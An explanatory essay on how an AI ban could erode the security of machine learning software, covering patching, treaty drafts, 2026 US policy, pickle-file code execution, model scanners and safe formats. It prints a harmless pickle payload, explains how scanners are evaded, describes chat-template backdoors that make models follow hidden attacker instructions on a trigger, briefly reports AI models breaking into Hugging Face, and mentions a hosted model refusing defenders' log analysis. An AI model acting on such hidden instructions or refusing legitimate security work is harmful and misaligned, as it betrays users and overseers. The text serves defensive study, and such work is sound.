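# Security Decay of Machine Learning Software Under an AI Ban

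## What would a ban on machine learning software take away?

Machine learning software is the code people use to build, train and run AI models. Like all large programs, it contains mistakes, some of which let an attacker take control of the computer running it. Users stay reasonably safe because maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software, keep fixing these mistakes and releasing corrected versions. If a government or treaty banned some of this software, that work could stop while existing copies stayed on people's machines. Security decay is what happens when official maintenance and distribution end and attackers gain more ways over time to exploit the software or the supply of copies of it.

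Critics of AI bans can object that people would keep using banned software, that their copies would become more dangerous, and that the ban would cause some of the harm its supporters want to prevent. Whether this objection is a good one depends first on what the ban would remove, and the proposals circulating in 2026 differ widely on that.

### The software and where people get it

A framework is a software library for building, training and running machine learning models. Two widely used frameworks are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's TensorFlow. A framework supplies the code that multiplies large grids of numbers on a graphics chip and the code that works out how each number should change after a wrong answer, so a programmer who wants to train an image classifier does not have to write either. It also includes functions for saving a finished model to disk and loading it again.

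Training produces model weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine what a model does. Developers distribute them as files. A program has to load the file and do the arithmetic, so a person who runs a model at home needs the weights and either a framework or a smaller program that does the same job. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the file for anyone to download and adapt. With a hosted model, such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the file and answers requests over the internet.

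Code and weights reach users by separate routes. Python code comes mostly from a package registry, a public store of installable software. The main registry is the Python Package Index, from which one short command fetches a framework and the smaller packages it needs. Weights come mostly from a model hub. The American company Hugging Face runs the best-known hub, which *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes as a vast, open repository of models, datasets and applications. In the week from 27 July 2026, users added almost four petabytes of public and private material to it, according to figures from the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, that The Next Web reported. Anyone may upload to a hub, so an official channel is only a place where the recognised maintainers themselves publish, such as their own page on Hugging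 Face, their entry in the registry or their code repository.

A security patch is a change that removes a known vulnerability. When maintenance stops, the last available version becomes a frozen release, which gets no more patches. Anyone who has the code can then start a fork, a separately developed copy, and patch it. Some forks are excellent but others are malicious, and newcomers have little way to tell which is which except provenance, meaning evidence of who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

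### From a private report to a repaired machine

Suppose a researcher discovers that a framework's loading function uses a length written in the weight file without checking it. A file with a false length makes the program write beyond the memory set aside for it, which an attacker can exploit to run their own code. Files in Python's pickle format can carry such code even without a bug. Fixing the bug takes five stages, each of which depends on something a ban could remove.

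1. *Private report.* The researcher needs a confidential address and somebody with the authority to act on the message. If the project has disbanded, the remaining choices are silence, sale to a buyer who wants the flaw for attacks, or open publication, which attackers can read as easily as users.
2. *Fix.* Maintainers reproduce the fault, write the patch out of public view and test it on many combinations of chip and operating system. This takes people who know the code and a bank of test machines, which somebody has to pay for.
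3. *Advisory.* The project publishes a notice with the affected versions and the first safe one, usually under an identifier from the CVE list, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Companies run scanners that compare such notices with the software on their machines. A frozen release can pass a scan simply because nobody is left to say that the new flaw affects it.
4. *Release.* Maintainers build the corrected version and upload it with credentials that only they hold. The registry has to be willing, and legally able, to host it.
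5. *Installation.* The user's tools look up the familiar name in the registry, find the newer version and check the download against a published fingerprint of the file. Users who have fixed their systems to an old version get nothing until they change that setting, so even a healthy project never reaches everyone.

Publishing a patch also lets attackers find the security hole it fixes by comparing the old code with the new. Users who cannot install the patch are therefore in more danger after its release than before. This matters a good deal if a ban covers only some countries. Maintainers elsewhere would keep publishing patches that attackers anywhere could study, and users under the ban could not legally download them.

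Hubs also need repair. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the intruder entered through the company's data-processing pipeline and reached a limited set of internal datasets and credentials. The company closed the hole, expelled the intruder and checked its public models for tampering. In its first account, it had found none. An official channel doesn't guarantee safety, but it has an owner who investigates and warns people, while an anonymous mirror site may have nobody to do either.

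### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the objection to a ban needs every one of the following claims.

1. A ban ends official maintenance. This turns on legal wording and on who keeps paying. A patch exemption, a clause that lets security fixes continue, would remove most of the support for it, and so would maintainers who carry on from a country outside the ban and can still reach users inside it.

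2. Use continues. The evidence here is already strong for open weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Hosted models behave quite differently: when the US Commerce Department required a licence in June 2026 for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models, the company could not check nationalities in real time and, for a while, switched the models off for every customer in the world. Nobody can do that to a file on a private disk.

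3. The remaining copies become less safe. Two separate mechanisms sit inside this premise. A frozen release collects known and unrepaired flaws, and the relevant evidence is how often researchers find serious flaws in frameworks and how soon attackers use them. Separately, people who can no longer download from the maintainers may pick up altered copies: weight files that run an attacker's code, or trojaned weights, which behave normally until a chosen trigger appears. For that mechanism one needs to know how common malicious uploads are, whether tests can detect a planted trigger, and what happened to users of other software that lost its official channels.

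4. The harm is large. Here the evidence is thinner, because it requires a count of exposed machines and some idea of what is on them. A hobbyist who runs an old model on a laptop with no network connection risks very little. A company whose server accepts files from strangers risks its customers' data.

5. The harm counts against the ban's own aim. Every prohibition has costs, and a cost is a reason to design the law better or to ask whether its benefits are worth it. To show that a ban defeats itself, a critic has to connect hacked machines to the particular danger that the ban addresses, and a ban aimed at human extinction sets that bar very high.

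The way companies already use these models also supports the second premise. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China warned that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products with no mention of its origin. They compared this with Huawei's network equipment. A congressional committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A warning is weaker than a ban, so the Huawei case shows little more than inertia. However, a radio on a mast is easier to find than a renamed model inside another product.

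### Who has argued something like this

No published statement among the closest ones puts the whole chain together. Each supplies a link or two.

In their June 2026 op-ed *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu argued that openness makes AI safer because more engineers can fix bugs in the software that runs the models and train unwanted behaviour out of the models. If they are right, a law that drives those engineers away makes the software worse, which is close to the third premise. Lambert and Xu did not draw that conclusion, and they did not discuss lost patches or users moving to unvetted forks. Their reasoning also fits code much better than weights, because a reader can inspect a loading function line by line but cannot find a hidden trigger by reading a billion numbers.

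Delangue bases his argument on the July break-in. His security team first tried a leading American hosted model, but its safeguards blocked the attack material. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 log entries. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini. His argument is that a ban would take a tool away from defenders, and it would apply even if every banned model came with perfect patches. It rests on one incident, and Delangue runs a business built around open models, but the refusals he describes are a real problem for anyone who has to examine an attack quickly.

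A July 2026 piece by JP Schnapper-Casteras for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, addresses the point about channels more directly. Citing the US cybersecurity agency, he noted that open-source software is part of the foundation of critical infrastructure, and he argued that the sensible course is to "secure that ecosystem, not sever parts of it." He also asked how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on local servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Those questions matter for security because someone has to maintain each of these copies. He did not consider what would happen to the copies over time.

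Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposes a ban but disputes the security reasoning of its other opponents. A group of large technology companies had written in a July letter that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety. Amodei answered that broad access seems at least as likely to help attackers as defenders, with biology as his main worry, and that testing before release should decide the matter. He objects to a ban on use by American businesses because most of those who would misuse the models are not American businesses. Even if he is right, abandoned copies could still be a hazard, because the people harmed would be their users, who need not be bad actors.

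### What MIRI's draft agreement removes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to lead to catastrophe, has drafted the most detailed text for an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a little below what near-frontier models of 2025 used, and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, which has its own cap of 10^23 FLOP.

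People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they concede that nobody can feasibly stop the use of those whose weights are public. Inspectors would monitor large clusters of AI chips, mainly to make sure that the chips run old models and do not train new ones. They would not monitor people or firms with less computing power than about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025. The plan thus deliberately allows use to continue. The 10^23 FLOP cap also leaves the developer of an old open-weight model plenty of room to retrain it lightly and publish a corrected version.

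The ban would affect frameworks through Article VIII, which restricts research. How much the article covers depends heavily on the version of the text. The 2025 agreement restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems." MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement uses the same wording. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also restricts any improvement in frontier methods that raises the "efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use," as well as training methods suited to consumer hardware.

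Restricted research is not automatically illegal in either version. A Research Controls division would sort it into Controlled work, which governments monitor and make available for review, and Banned work. The drafts forbid publishing, hosting, teaching, funding and other help only for Banned work. That prohibition would also apply to the official channels, so a registry that hosted a package containing Banned research would put its government in breach.

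### Would an ordinary framework release be lawful?

A typical framework release mixes security fixes with support for new chips, faster code and better ways to spread training over many machines. The two wordings apply differently to these changes.

| Change in the release | 2025 agreement | Book website's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a memory fault in the file loader | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
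| Training code that runs 5 percent faster | Unrestricted; the gain is not dramatic | Probably restricted |
| Faster training on consumer graphics cards | Unrestricted unless the gain is dramatic or helps evade the limits | Restricted |
| Faster running of finished models | Unrestricted on the text, doubtful on the notes | Unclear |
| New method for training across scattered machines | Restricted if it would allow superintelligence work outside monitored sites | Restricted |

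The "unclear" entry comes from a conflict within the draft. The restriction covers efficiency of "use," but it applies only to methods for creating frontier models, and the definition of those methods excludes any that do not change a model's parameters. Code that only makes a finished model run faster does not change them. The doubt in the other column comes from the notes to Article VIII, where Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train, and they include advances in the algorithms for running models. That would cover much more research than the word "dramatically" does.

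They have a reason to want the broader reading. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three every year, and much of that comes from small gains that add up. Twelve successive improvements of 10 percent multiply to slightly more than three. A rule that covers only dramatic steps could allow the whole trend to continue.

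Most speed gains in a framework, however, let a chip do the same operations in less time without changing the FLOP count. They erode the margin on unmonitored hardware by shortening the time it needs to reach a given total. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak rate would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 60 percent of peak, the time would fall to about 20 months, and even perfect use of the chips could not bring it below a year. Because these gains are limited, a regulator could allow them and still restrict better algorithms, although the draft on the book's website does not make this distinction.

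An ordinary release would probably be lawful under the text of the 2025 agreement, and a release containing only security fixes would be lawful under both drafts. If a release combined security fixes with other changes, maintainers under the stricter wording would have to separate the fixes or send the whole package for review, leaving users exposed while they waited. Under the agreement, researchers and organisations can ask the Research Controls division where the boundary lies. But in an emergency the Director-General of the coalition's technical body can move that boundary immediately for thirty days, and a cautious volunteer might decide it was easier to stop publishing.

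Regulated training runs raise a smaller problem. Before a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over all the training code, and inspectors approve a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run. An urgent patch to the framework mid-run would have to be within that set or wait.

Funding may affect maintenance more than any of these clauses. Companies that train large models pay for much of the work on frameworks, and a cap on training would weaken their reason to do so. But the agreement still lets them sell access to existing models, and paying customers give them a strong reason to keep their servers patched. Under this draft, maintenance looks more likely to slow than to stop.

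### Bans on weights, and the American debate of 2026

A law against distributing or possessing certain weights would have almost the opposite effect. PyTorch can load models from any country, so a ban on particular models would leave the framework, its registry entry and its patches in place, and the flaw in the loading function would still be fixed. The ban would remove the developer's page on the hub, including the original file to compare a copy against, any corrected versions, and a place to report problems. Later users would depend on mirrors and renamed copies. If possession were a crime, a user whose copy turned out to be malicious would also have a reason not to tell anyone. Security would decay mainly because of doubtful copies, and much less because of missing patches.

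The United States debated a similar restriction through the summer of 2026. Chinese open-weight models had become cheap and good enough for wide use, and Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July increased concern in Washington. Reports followed that officials were considering measures to keep American companies from using Chinese open models, an idea that the Atlantic Council piece traced to an earlier proposal by Senator Josh Hawley. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies objected in a letter on 22 July, citing a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. In August, MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposed instead that models of any origin undergo the same mandatory safety testing.

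No general ban followed. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October Congress had turned to the government's own purchases. A House bill, H.R. 10670, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and require them to remove such models from existing systems, with limited exceptions that include security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar a list of Chinese developers' models from the Department of Defense. It would also cover "derivative models," which include versions that have been further trained, compressed or merged with another model, and models trained substantially on a restricted model's outputs. Neither provision had become law.

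The derivative clause settles Schnapper-Casteras's question about improved copies for one department. It also shows how much a wider ban could cover. The maker of Cursor, a popular American coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters substantially retrained a model from Alibaba for its own use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from 20 November. A commercial ban with the Senate's definition would cover both models, and the companies' own engineers would have to stop maintaining them.

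The plan that officials were discussing in November was much milder. It would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, and AsiaOne describes the aim as discouraging their use without new restrictions. Such a rule would not close any registry or take down any hub page. The procurement bills would make agencies remove the models from their systems, but would also leave these public channels open to everyone else.

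## How can a model file run an attacker's code?

A weight file can take over a computer if its format allows instructions to be stored with the numbers, which could not do so by themselves. The risk of downloading an altered copy from an unknown mirror therefore depends heavily on the format. Pickle, the traditional format in machine learning, is the most dangerous one in common use.

### Pickle files are small programs

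Pickle is Python's general tool for saving objects, and it works on almost any of them. A programmer can use it to write a trained model to disk and load it later with its layers and settings intact. Turning the stored file back into objects in a running program is called deserialization.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a saved object. When a program loads the file, an interpreter inside Python, the Pickle Machine, carries out the instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where each new value goes on top. An example in the Python documentation's *pickletools* chapter rebuilds the pair (1, 2): one instruction puts 1 on the stack, the next puts 2 on top of it, another replaces the two numbers with a pair, and the last stops the machine. The value then on top of the stack is the loaded object.

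A neural network is harder to rebuild than a pair of numbers because its parts belong to classes that a library's programmers defined. Pickle therefore lets a class specify a function that can recreate its objects. The saved file contains the function's name and its arguments, and when Pickle loads the file, it imports the function and calls it with those arguments. By default, Pickle will import any function named in the file, including functions that run commands on the computer.

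The machine can do harm even though it has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 blog post from the New York security company Trail of Bits, pointed out that importing and calling are enough to reach everything else that Python can do. Sometimes importing alone is enough, since Python runs a module's code when it imports the module.

The official Python documentation contains a harmless 35-byte demonstration: `cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`, where each `\n` stands for a line break. The machine reads it as six instructions.

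| Bytes | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `c`, then `os` and `system` | Imports the function `system` from Python's `os` module | function |
| `(` | Adds a marker | function, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'` | Adds a piece of text | function, marker, text |
| `t` | Packs everything above the marker into a set of arguments | function, arguments |
| `R` | Calls the function with those arguments | 0 |
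| `.` | Stops and returns the top value | empty |

The function `os.system` passes its text to the operating system as a command, and the `echo` command prints words. The screen shows "hello world" at the fifth instruction. The 0 that remains is what the operating system returns when a command succeeds.

The command has already run by the time the sixth instruction returns a useless 0 to the program instead of a model. Inspecting the loaded object or deciding not to use it therefore can't prevent the attack.

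A real attacker would also make the file return what the victim expects instead of a useless 0. Trail of Bits wrote a tool, Fickling, that can insert a command into an existing pickle file, and used it on a saved list. When loaded, the altered file printed a message and then returned the complete original list. A similar change to a model from PyTorch's tutorial produced a file that, when loaded, listed everything in the current folder and sent it to a remote server. The victim gets a working model and has no reason to be suspicious. Ordinary antivirus software may not recognise anything in the file either, because the file can do its damage by naming functions already on the victim's machine.

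Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. The maintainers said they would consider more warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure a model came from somebody trustworthy. That answer is reasonable while the developer's own page exists, but much less helpful to a user whose only source is a mirror.

### How much pickle is left

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent contained pickle files and 21 percent offered their models only as pickle files. Users downloaded the pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month.

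Pickle files are much less common among newer models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The two surveys identified pickle files in slightly different ways, but most of the gap probably reflects the age of the models. Developers of new models have largely moved to safer formats, while old files remain in pickle format. The newer pickle-based models still include some from major developers such as Nvidia and IBM, and one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

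A ban would freeze this stock. New releases would no longer gradually move people away from pickle, so anyone still using old models would have to switch themselves.

### Loaders that permit only a few functions

One way to make pickle safer is to restrict what its machine may import. PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, does this with a setting called `weights_only`, which has been on by default since version 2.6. With the setting on, according to notes in PyTorch's source code, the loader imports no functions by name and instead looks up each name in a fixed table of what plain weights need: types of tensor (grids of numbers), the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few simple containers. Since `os.system` is not in the table, the "hello world" file would fail at its first instruction.

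The restricted loader works well if a file contains only a table of named weights, which is how PyTorch recommends saving a model, but many files contain more. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 of them (15.4 percent) had at least one file that the loader would reject. The functions it would reject often came from respectable libraries such as NumPy. In a separate test on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, the loader blocked every malicious model but also 95 harmless ones. All 95 belonged to four libraries: flair for text, PyAnnote for audio, and two that run the YOLO family of image-recognition models.

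When a model fails to load, the error message suggests that users who trust the file either add the missing functions to the table or switch the restriction off. The flair library makes this choice for its users by switching the restriction off in its own code. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends unrestricted loading for old files that contain a whole model object, not just its weights. The protection is therefore weakest for old files, which are what people would be left with after a ban.

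PyTorch also warns that the restricted loader doesn't prevent a file from crashing the program and may not prevent every memory fault. *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) describes one such memory fault. Even so, for files it accepts, the loader blocks the method that almost all known malicious models use.

### A separate policy for each library

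Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, to load some of the harmless models that PyTorch's single table excludes. A library's source code defines its models' classes, so it shows which functions a genuine model could need. PickleBall starts with the model's class and permits the rebuilding function that the class specifies or, if there is none, the class itself. It then does the same for the types of the object's parts, and for the types of their parts, until none remain.

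The result is two lists, one of names a file may import and one of functions it may call. For the 16 libraries in the test, the import lists ran from 767 to 1,816 names, while the call lists had only 61 to 64. If a file imports something outside the lists, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Models can therefore still load when their files contain leftover training records that nobody reads.

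PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the 252 harmless ones (79.8 percent), compared with 157 (62.3 percent) for PyTorch's loader. It failed to load most of the YOLO models, mainly because their files refer to the same function by different names.

This approach suits abandoned software rather well, because a policy has to change only when the library does. PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to produce a policy, so a user with an old copy of the library's source could make one without the maintainers' help. However, Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their analysis would work, and few hobbyists would manage that. An attacker might also do harm by combining permitted calls, although Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that had done so.

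### Scanners and their errors

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it and reports anything that looks dangerous. Three scanners are in common use. ModelScan checks for functions on a forbidden list, while Trail of Bits' Fickling checks that every import is on a permitted list. PickleScan combines both methods, and Hugging Face runs it on pickle files in its hub.

Qin and colleagues tested all three, along with their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates in the table count only the files each tool managed to scan.

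| Scanner | Files scanned | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

PickleScan was very good at catching attacks, but because malicious files are rare, its false alarms would far outnumber its correct warnings. Suppose one file in a thousand is malicious. Among a thousand files, a scanner with PickleScan's error rates would flag the malicious one and about 287 harmless ones, so fewer than one warning in 250 would be right. In an earlier part of the study, on a smaller set of 706 harmless models, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177, or 25.1 percent.

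The labels on Hugging Face have the same weakness. Of 8,859 pickle files in the survey with a scan result, a third were labeled "caution" and 21 were labeled "unsafe." Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use `getattr`, a function that fetches part of an object by name and that attackers also use. People who see warnings like these every day learn to ignore them.

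Fickling's figure is nearly the opposite of what its maker, Trail of Bits, reported. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes a permitted list compiled from 3,000 pickle files in top Hugging Face repositories, and a test in which the tool caught every malicious file and correctly passed 99 percent of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default settings, which they say permit only a few built-in names such as `set` and `bool`, so the two tests probably measured different lists. Trail of Bits also made its malicious examples by inserting commands into files from its own clean set, which is an easier test than attacks designed by others. A user would do well to check which list is active before relying on either number.

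### Why attackers get past scanners

A scanner can miss an attack when the framework loads files that the scanner doesn't check. For example, a framework may accept a model inside several kinds of archive, or load a second file along with the first, while the scanner handles only some of these cases. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) counted 22 ways in which five major frameworks load pickle data. Existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely.

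A complete forbidden list would have to include every function that can run code, directly or through another function, in every Python library that might be on the victim's machine. Trail of Bits called this impossible in practice, and supported the claim by uploading a malicious test file to Hugging Face that the scanners there did not detect. Liu and colleagues found 133 functions that attackers could exploit, and even the best scanner failed to stop 89 percent of them. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine of 84 malicious models, and five of the nine used functions missing from its list.

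When researchers report such functions, maintainers add them to the list, and the scanner improves until somebody finds more. If maintenance stops, the list stops growing while attackers keep searching, so this type of scanner becomes less effective over time. A permitted list will wrongly reject harmless files that use newer functions, which is a nuisance, but it will also block any function invented after the list was written. It is therefore the better choice for somebody who expects no more updates.

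### Looking at what the file does with a function

DITTO looks at how a file uses each function to try to avoid having to choose between missed attacks and constant false alarms. The function's name alone isn't enough, because `getattr`, for example, can fetch a normal part of a YOLO model or be one step in an attack.

DITTO first lets the real framework open the file, so that it finds the same pickle data the framework would. Just before the Pickle Machine starts, DITTO takes over and runs an imitation of it. The imitation carries out routine steps such as building a list. When it reaches a potentially dangerous import, call or change to an object, it records what would have happened and which earlier results the operation depended on, without performing it. This also catches a trick that Qin and colleagues discovered, in which a file first alters one of Python's own lookup tables so that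 a later, harmless-looking import fetches something dangerous. ModelScan labeled both of their examples safe.

DITTO then discards every step unrelated to a suspicious one, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. A language model reads the remaining steps and judges whether the file is just rebuilding a model. The full record for one malicious file from Hugging Face had 258 steps. In the two that mattered, the file imported `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, and passed it text the attacker had written.

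DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and, on average over three runs, wrongly flagged seven of the 959 harmless ones. Removing the step that shortens the record raised the false alarms from seven to 50, so much of the accuracy comes from giving the language model less to read. The perfect detection score doesn't show how DITTO would do against an attacker who had studied it, because the collection consists of attacks researchers already knew about, including two Qin and colleagues wrote themselves. Such an attacker could plant text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once, and DITTO still recognised the attack.

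DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. It made no errors with Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command but did no real damage. The default is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which DITTO reaches through a hosting service. A ban on Chinese weights could therefore make the standard version of the best scanner unavailable, and someone would have to choose a replacement model and retest the scanner with it.

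### Formats that hold no instructions

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 so that loading a model file would not run code from it. A safetensors file starts with a header that gives each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that reads the file copies the numbers into memory. The format cannot express instructions such as "import this" or "call that," so it needs no list of what is forbidden or permitted.

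In March 2023, EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, paid Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings from a week's work by two consultants, with three rated medium severity and none rated high. They gave the library their top mark for memory safety, partly because its core, written in Rust, contained no code that bypasses Rust's safety checks. They rated its handling of incoming data "weak".

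The library did not check whether a file ended where its header said it should. An attacker could attach extra data to make one file valid in two formats, so that two programs would load different models from it. The library did reject headers that listed the same name twice, but other programs that read the format might keep either the first entry or the last. Neither problem lets an attacker run code, but both matter to anyone who tests a model in one program and uses it in another, because the tested model may have different weights from the one in use.

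The other popular safe format is GGUF, which people use mostly to run language models on their own machines. It packs weights, settings and a chat template into a single file. Like safetensors, it stores data in fixed fields and has no equivalent of pickle's import and call instructions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no dangerous operations in either format.

### What can still go wrong with a safe format

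A safe weight file often comes with other files that are unsafe to run. Some repositories include Python files that define an unusual model's structure, and the loading library runs them if the user agrees. This code can do anything Python can, whatever format the weights are in. PickleBall doesn't cover it either, because Kellas and colleagues excluded bundled programs from the attacks they set out to stop.

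Pickle files also tend to turn up alongside models stored in safe formats. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository for people with older software. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were first released in safe formats, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of all three with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. A user who sees the word "safetensors" on the page and downloads the whole folder gets the pickle file too.

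An attacker can also exploit bugs in the programs that read model files. The false length described earlier, which makes a loader write beyond its memory, works even if the file contains no instructions. The reader for safetensors is small and written in a language that turns most such mistakes into crashes. Many programs that read GGUF are larger and written in C or C++, which offer much less protection. No file format removes this risk completely, and because these bugs have to be patched, this is the part of the problem that grows when maintenance stops.

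### Instructions hidden in chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one long piece of text, with markers that show where each message begins and who wrote it. The markers differ between models, so developers supply a chat template, a short program that puts the text together. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language that websites use to fill in their pages, and can contain conditions and loops. The template runs every time the user sends a message.

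Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed what an attacker can do by changing only this part of a GGUF file. If *T*(*m*) is the text that the honest template makes from a conversation *m*, the altered template *T′* works as follows:

- *T′*(*m*) = *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase
- *T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

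Here *p* is the attacker's instruction, placed where the operator's instructions normally go. The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. It doesn't change the weights, so a user who compared them with the developer's originals would find no difference.

The attack worked on 18 models from seven families, in four programs for running them. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent, and in other tests the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80 percent of the time. Without the trigger, Fogel and colleagues measured no loss of quality. *BadTemplate* (2026) also puts its hidden instruction into the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the user's message, and applies the method to models that sort text into categories.

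An altered template does more damage in an agent, a model that can use tools, than in a chatbot. Fogel and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose template contains an instruction to add password-stealing code to the program it is writing when a certain phrase comes up. They ran 3,868 trials on two standard tests for agents, and the altered templates got past every defence that the tests offered. Those defences check messages and documents for hostile instructions, but these instructions were in the template. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the files.

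In 2024, researchers found that a malicious template could also run commands on the computer, because llama-cpp-python, a popular program for running GGUF models, gave templates access to the rest of Python. The fix was to run templates in a sandbox, a closed environment without that access. A sandbox doesn't stop a template from inserting hidden instructions, because templates normally add text to the conversation.

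Safetensors models also have templates, usually in a separate text file next to the weights that a user can open and read. GGUF stores the template inside a large binary file that few people inspect.

The GGUF problem already exists without a ban. Large developers usually publish full-size weights, and volunteers produce the compressed GGUF versions that most people run, so users already rely on strangers for the template. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A small group of volunteers could review that many and publish a list of the good ones, which would stay valid for as long as people used the old models.

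### Converting old files once

Without official support or a maintainer's help, a user can permanently replace their pickle files by loading each one a last time, saving its weights as safetensors and deleting the original.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors means loading it one last time, and that load is the risky step. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the conversion script supplied with safetensors opened pickle files with no restriction, so a malicious file could have attacked the machine converting it. The sensible procedure is to convert on a machine with no network connection and nothing of value on it, with PyTorch's restricted loader on. Setting PyTorch's environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` imposes the restriction on every call to `torch.load`, even when a library such as flair disables it. Most files will convert this way. The user also has to keep a copy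 of the library that defines the model's structure, since safetensors saves only the numbers.

Some of the remaining files will load under a PickleBall policy. On the isolated machine, the user can load the others without restrictions, save the weights as safetensors, and copy only the new file off the machine. This leaves any hostile code behind, because the safetensors format has no place for code. But code that ran during the load could have changed the weights before the user saved them. Trail of Bits described this possibility in 2021, including changes that depend on the date or the computer's name. A file that needs this treatment and comes from an unknown source is probably not worth keeping.

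After that, a user who refuses every new pickle file is safe from the attacks that make up almost all known malicious models. Refusing bundled Python code removes another route, though some unusual models won't run without it. Avoiding hidden instructions in a template takes a little more effort, because the user has to replace the template with one saved from the developer's page or read it line by line. If the program that reads the model file has flaws, the user can isolate it but can't repair it without a programmer's help. Conversion doesn't remove trojans from a model's weights.

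So the premise that remaining copies become less safe is weaker for malicious files than for missing patches. Pickle was dangerous long before anybody proposed a ban, and the best protection against it, converting the file to a safer format, doesn't expire. But people have to do the conversion, and the hundreds of millions of monthly downloads from pickle-only repositories suggest that many wouldn't. Conversion is also much more useful before a ban than after. While the developer's page is still up, a user can compare the original file's fingerprint with the published one and know whose weights the converted copy contains. Once the page is gone, conversion still removes the instructions, but it doesn't show whose weights they are.

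## Can hidden behaviour planted in model weights be detected?

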